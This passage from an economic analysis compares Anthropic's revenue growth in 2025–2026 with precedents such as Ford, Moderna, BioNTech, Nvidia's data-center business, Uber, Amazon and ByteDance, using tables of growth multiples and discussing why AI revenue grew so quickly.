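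Comparing revenue as a share of national output favors companies from when the economy was smaller. Ford's 1916 sales were about 0.4% of US output. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, was about 0.2% of US output for Anthropic and about 1.3% for Nvidia's data-center business. These shares only indicate scale, since revenue includes foreign sales and the cost of supplies, which GDP leaves out. An August estimate by You and Bye put the whole generative AI market at about 0.1% of the world economy.

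### Growth multiples on reported revenue

The next table uses revenue that companies reported for completed periods, not run rates. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is private, and its figures come from a staff memo that the press obtained in 2021. A dash means there is no figure reliable enough to use.

| Company | Start | End | Time | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioNTech | €482 million (2020) | €19.0 billion (2021) | 1 year | 39 |
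| Moderna | $803 million (2020) | $18.5 billion (2021) | 1 year | 23 |
| Anthropic | $1.38 billion (Q3 2025) | $17.0 billion (Q3 2026) | 1 year | 12.3 |
| Anthropic | $386 million (2024) | $4.59 billion (2025) | 1 year | 11.9 |
| Coinbase | $1.28 billion (2020) | $7.84 billion (2021) | 1 year | 6.1 |
| Nvidia, data center | $4.28 billion (quarter to April 2023) | $22.6 billion (quarter to April 2024) | 1 year | 5.3 |
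| Uber | $495 million (2014) | $2.0 billion (2015) | 1 year | 4.0 |
| Amazon | $610 million (1998) | $1.64 billion (1999) | 1 year | 2.7 |
| Nvidia, data center | $51.2 billion (quarter to October 2025) | $107.6 billion (quarter to October 2026) | 1 year | 2.1 |
| ByteDance | about $16 billion (2019) | $34.3 billion (2020) | 1 year | 2.1 |
| General Motors | $2.25 billion (1942) | $3.80 billion (1943) | 1 year | 1.7 |
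| Ford | $9 million (1909) | $207 million (1916) | 7 years | 23 |
| Boeing | – | over $600 million (1944) | – | – |

Google, Zoom and Snowflake, which the Axios column did mention, had multiples of between 2 and 4.3 from similar starting sizes.

### The vaccine makers

Moderna and BioNTech both grew faster than Anthropic over a calendar year, and Moderna started with twice Anthropic's revenue. Both sold messenger RNA vaccines for COVID-19. BioNTech, a German company, developed its vaccine with Pfizer and received a share of Pfizer's profits from it. Moderna sold its own vaccine, which according to TipRanks brought in $17.67 billion in 2021, or 96% of the company's revenue.

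Moderna grew by a larger multiple than Anthropic when measured by calendar year, partly because its 2020 revenue includes almost no vaccine sales. Regulators first authorized the vaccine that December. Anthropic can come out ahead when the comparison uses quarters a year apart. Moderna's revenue rose from $571 million in the last quarter of 2020 to $7.2 billion in the last quarter of 2021, a multiple of 12.6, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Anthropic's rose from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion a year later, a multiple of 14.7 from a larger start.

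VandeHei excludes government contracts, which removes both vaccine makers. There is a case for doing so, because governments ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance, during an emergency, for people who mostly paid nothing. A company selling this way doesn't have to win over customers one at a time, and its orders stop when the emergency ends.

But the exclusion is a poor test of whether revenue will last. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, sold almost entirely to private customers who chose to trade. Its revenue grew sixfold in 2021 as the price of bitcoin climbed, then fell 59% the next year. Of the commercial companies in the table that started from around $1 billion in revenue, Coinbase also came closest to Anthropic's growth, with about half its multiple.

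### Single quarters of the same size

Anthropic's growth was most unusual in the first half of 2026, though each of those two quarters, taken alone, had a close match. The table pairs Anthropic's quarters with earlier ones that started from similar revenue.

| Business | Quarter | Revenue | Revenue in the next quarter | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioNTech | Q1 2021 | €2.05 billion | €5.31 billion | 2.6 |
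| Moderna | Q1 2021 | $1.94 billion | $4.35 billion | 2.2 |
| **Anthropic** | Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | $4.73 billion | 2.3 |
| Nvidia, data center | To April 2023 | $4.28 billion | $10.32 billion | 2.4 |
| **Anthropic** | Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | 2.4 |
| Nvidia, data center | To July 2023 | $10.32 billion | $14.51 billion | 1.4 |
| **Anthropic** | Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion | 1.5 |

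Anthropic's growth closely matches Nvidia's three years earlier. In the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT's success, technology companies rushed to buy the chips used to train and run AI models, and Nvidia made nearly all of them. Its data-center revenue grew 2.4-fold in one quarter and 41% in the next. Anthropic's revenue grew 2.4-fold from a slightly larger base, then 47%.

Unlike the other companies, Anthropic had two such quarters in a row. Moderna's growth dropped to 14% in the quarter after its surge, and BioNTech's to 15%. Nvidia's data-center revenue had risen only 18% in the quarter before its surge. Anthropic grew 8.3-fold over three quarters, from $2.04 billion to $16.96 billion. Over three quarters, Moderna grew 3.7-fold and BioNTech 2.7-fold from a similar size, and Nvidia's data-center business grew fourfold from $3.62 billion.

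Nvidia's data-center business was only part of the company, though by far the larger part after 2023. Sales of chips for video games and other uses grew more slowly, so Nvidia as a whole grew only 1.9-fold in its best quarter of 2023. A strict comparison between companies would use that lower figure.

A full year from the same starting size would be a fairer comparison than one quarter, but Anthropic's year from that point isn't over. Nvidia's data-center revenue grew 5.3-fold in the four quarters after April 2023. To match that from a starting quarter of $4.73 billion, Anthropic would need about $25 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2027. Its run rate would have to grow 5% to 6% a month from October's level, a little faster than in August and September 2026 but much slower than in October.

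### Nvidia in 2026

Nvidia added far more revenue in dollars than Anthropic did, even in Anthropic's best year. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ended October 25, 2026, up $56.4 billion from $51.2 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $15.6 billion over nearly the same year, about 28% as much.

NVIDIA (2026) reports data-center revenue of $89.0 billion for the previous quarter, so this revenue rose by $18.6 billion in three months. That increase was larger than Anthropic's total revenue for the third quarter.

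Nvidia's and Anthropic's growth both come from the AI boom. Anthropic rents computers that contain Nvidia's chips, as well as others that use chips designed by Google and Amazon, so some of what customers pay for Claude becomes revenue at Nvidia. Nvidia is the only business in the table that matched Anthropic's growth in a quarter without a pandemic, but because of this shared origin, its record is evidence that the AI boom as a whole was unusual and isn't an independent precedent from an earlier era.

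### Uber, Amazon and ByteDance

Uber, Amazon and ByteDance are better precedents for growth that depended on millions of separate purchases. None came close to Anthropic's multiple.

Uber's revenue quadrupled in 2015, from about the size of Anthropic's in 2024, and then roughly doubled each year. Uber mostly counted only its own share of each fare as revenue, which first exceeded $30 billion in 2022. If it had counted everything customers paid for rides and meals, it would have passed that threshold five years earlier, in 2017, when they paid $34.4 billion. For Anthropic, the choice between gross and net accounting shifts such dates by weeks or a few months, because the cloud companies keep a much smaller share of its sales and its revenue was growing much faster.

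Some of the growth that took Uber past $30 billion in revenue in 2022 was also inorganic. The company had bought Transplace, a freight business, late in 2021, and it changed its contracts in Britain in a way that let it record whole fares as revenue.

Amazon grew fastest when it was tiny. Its revenue grew ninefold in 1997, from $16 million. By the time its revenue had passed Anthropic's 2024 level, it was growing 2.7-fold a year. Amazon had to buy, store and ship each book, so it needed more stock and warehouse space before it could sell more.

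ByteDance's growth is the most impressive of the three because the company was already so large. Its revenue, mostly from advertising in its Chinese apps, rose 111% in 2020 from about $16 billion. Anthropic's twelve-month revenue also grew from $16 billion to $34 billion, but in under four months, between early June and late September 2026.

### Ford and the wartime manufacturers

Ford introduced the Model T in October 1908. In 2026 dollars, Ford's sales rose from about $0.3 billion in the 1909 fiscal year to $6 billion seven years later, in 1916. Anthropic's 2024 revenue was nearly the same as Ford's 1909 sales, and its revenue over the previous twelve months reached $6 billion about 14 months after the end of 2024.

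Ford grew by cutting prices, so its output rose faster than its revenue. It sold about 19,000 cars in fiscal 1910 and 472,000 in fiscal 1916, a 25-fold increase, while revenue rose 12-fold because revenue per car fell by half. Anthropic's price cuts in 2026 likewise made use grow faster than revenue.

Boeing, which built the B-17 and B-29 bombers, grew from about 4,000 workers in 1939 to nearly 50,000 in 1944. Its 1944 sales exceeded $600 million, or about $11 billion in 2026 dollars, which is roughly Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Even if Boeing's 1939 sales were only $5 million, which is surely too low, they would have grown an average of 2.6-fold a year over the five years. Sales may have grown much faster in one of those years, but from a small base.

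General Motors was the largest American military contractor of the war and published full accounts throughout. Its sales in 1944 were $4.26 billion, or about $79 billion in 2026 dollars, very close to Anthropic's run rate at the end of October 2026. However, it was already the world's largest carmaker before the war, and it grew 69% in its best wartime year. For businesses of Anthropic's size, the figures from these two companies support VandeHei's remark about wartime manufacturing, but small aircraft makers or new shipyards may have grown by larger multiples.

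### Growth after $10 billion

Most companies in the comparison grew by well under 100% in the year after they first reported more than $10 billion in annual revenue.

| Company | First year above $1 billion | First year above $10 billion | First year above $30 billion | Growth in the year after passing $10 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 1999 | 2006 | 2010 | 39% |
| Uber | 2015 | 2018 | 2022 | 26% |
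| ByteDance | – | 2019 | 2020 | 111% |
| Nvidia, data center (years to January) | 2018 | 2022 | 2024 | 41% |
| Moderna | 2021 | 2021 | never | 4% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 | not yet known |

Amazon kept growing 28% to 41% a year through 2011 and has never reported a fall in annual revenue. Uber's revenue fell 14% in 2020, when people stopped traveling, and then recovered. ByteDance reportedly grew about 70% in 2021 and more slowly after that.

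Nvidia is the exception to the usual slowdown. Two years after its data-center business first passed $10 billion, that business's growth jumped to over 200%. Growth slowed to 66% by the quarter that ended in October 2025, then rose to 117% in the July quarter of 2026 and was 110% in the October quarter. Nvidia expected total revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, 12% more than in the October quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). So a business several times the size of Anthropic can speed up again, at least while its customers are in an investment boom.

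Moderna's revenue instead rose slightly to $19.3 billion in 2022, then fell 64% in 2023. BNN Bloomberg's *Moderna beats quarterly revenue estimates on resilient COVID shot sales* (2026) gives 2025 sales of $1.94 billion, about a tenth of the peak. AlphaStreet's *Moderna Reports 4Q Revenue Of $678 Million, Projects 2026 Growth* reports that revenue fell a further 40% in 2025. BioNTech's revenue fell by more than four-fifths between 2021 and 2024, and Boeing's fell by more than 90% after World War II.

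In all of these cases, the revenue disappeared because customers no longer needed the product. Most people had been vaccinated or infected, the war had ended, and at Coinbase the speculation had died down. Ford's and Amazon's customers kept needing cars and household goods. Anthropic's customers are closer to Ford's and Amazon's, since companies will keep needing software and office work, though they may not keep buying it from Anthropic.

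Anthropic's products also go out of date unusually fast, whereas Ford sold the Model T for 19 years. Cape Fear Advisors, citing the S-1, reports that more than four-fifths of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models launched since the beginning of April. Customers moved to the new models quickly, which is encouraging, but it means Anthropic has to win most of its revenue again every few months.

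The same article shows how hard it is to predict Anthropic's next year from its short history. Cape Fear Advisors start from $67.8 billion, which is four times the third quarter's revenue. They calculate revenue of about $82 billion for the next year if that quarter's slowdown continues, but every growth rate they measured from the filing gives at least $193 billion. They wrote this at the end of October, before Anthropic published its run rate of $81 billion. Revenue of $82 billion would now mean almost no growth after October, so the low estimate looks too pessimistic unless customers start to leave. Revenue of $193 billion would mean 2.8-fold growth in a year, more than any company in the table managed after passing $10 billion except Nvidia's data-center business in its best year.

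### Why AI revenue can grow faster than earlier products

Anthropic had advantages that Ford lacked and Amazon had only in part: existing cloud services, billing by use, a product that needs no shipping, and investors willing to pay for computing in advance.

Duprey argues that the spread of cloud services helped Anthropic grow quickly. Salesforce had to spend years persuading businesses to keep customer data on someone else's computers. By the time Anthropic launched Claude, most large companies already rented computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, had approved those suppliers and connected their software through APIs, so they could try Claude without building anything new. This spared Anthropic a delay, but it can't explain why Anthropic outgrew Snowflake and Zoom, which also ran on rented cloud computers and sold to companies that used them.

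Anthropic charges by use, so its revenue could rise without new sales as existing customers used Claude more. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose 12.5-fold in the twelve months to September 2026, from 950 to 11,900. Revenue grew by almost the same multiple. Some of the additional customers were probably already buying Claude but spending less than $100,000. Snowflake also charges by use, so this billing method can't fully explain Anthropic's growth. It probably matters more for AI agents than for data storage, because a single instruction to an agent can set off hours of paid work.

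Anthropic doesn't ship physical goods, but supply can still limit its growth. It needs computers to produce every token, and it ran short of them in the spring of 2026. Moderna and Nvidia's data-center business do sell physical goods, and each has still more than doubled its revenue in a single quarter. Moderna sold 13 million vaccine doses in the last quarter of 2020 and 297 million in the same quarter of 2021.

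All three companies relied on others for much of their production capacity. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, Moderna hired contract manufacturers such as Lonza in Switzerland, and Anthropic rents data centers. Tully puts Anthropic's own capital spending in the first half of 2026 at $482 million, or about three cents for each dollar of revenue. Cape Fear Advisors report that Anthropic's headcount rose just over fivefold between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026, while its quarterly revenue rose 59-fold.

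Although Anthropic rented capacity, it still spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Its revenue that year was less than $4.6 billion, and its operating loss rose to $8.06 billion from $2.98 billion in 2024. Without outside investors, Anthropic could not have trained and run the models that customers were buying in 2026.

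Investors' money was only part of what produced the growth. Uber had operating losses of about $10 billion from 2016 to 2018 and ended that period with annual revenue of $11 billion. Anthropic lost $11 billion in 2024 and 2025 and then took in $33 billion in the next nine months. Mowshowitz notes that by October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it on hand. Amazon, Google and others had paid for the data centers, so much of the capital behind Anthropic's growth was on their balance sheets.

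Renting gave Anthropic flexibility as it grew, but Tully reports that it has begun in some cases to buy the chips for data centers that other companies operate, which requires far more capital. He counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts, 70% of which by value cannot be canceled, so Anthropic will have much less flexibility if demand falls.

These advantages help explain the speed, but the comparison is still fair because VandeHei's claim was about how fast revenue grew, regardless of who built the infrastructure. Nearly every software company since about 2010 has had access to cloud services and venture capital, and none of them grew like this. Anthropic did because customers wanted far more of Claude's work once agents could finish long tasks. The comparison is weaker as a judgment of how well the companies were run, because Ford had to build its own factory at Highland Park and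 work out how to run a moving assembly line before it could sell half a million cars a year.

### The strongest form of the claim

You and Bye were more cautious than VandeHei, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic were growing "about as fast as, or faster than" any company of their size. They added that technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue extremely rarely grow over 100% in a year. Uber did it in 2017, ByteDance in 2020 and Nvidia in 2026, but their revenue roughly doubled, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier.

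"About as fast as" is justified for a single quarter, since BioNTech, Moderna and Nvidia's data-center business each had a quarter close to Anthropic's or better. But over three quarters, starting from quarterly revenue of about $2 billion, or $8 billion a year, Anthropic grew more than twice as much as any other company in the comparison. This is true even when sales to governments are counted, and inflation is far too small to close the gap with the vaccine makers or Nvidia.
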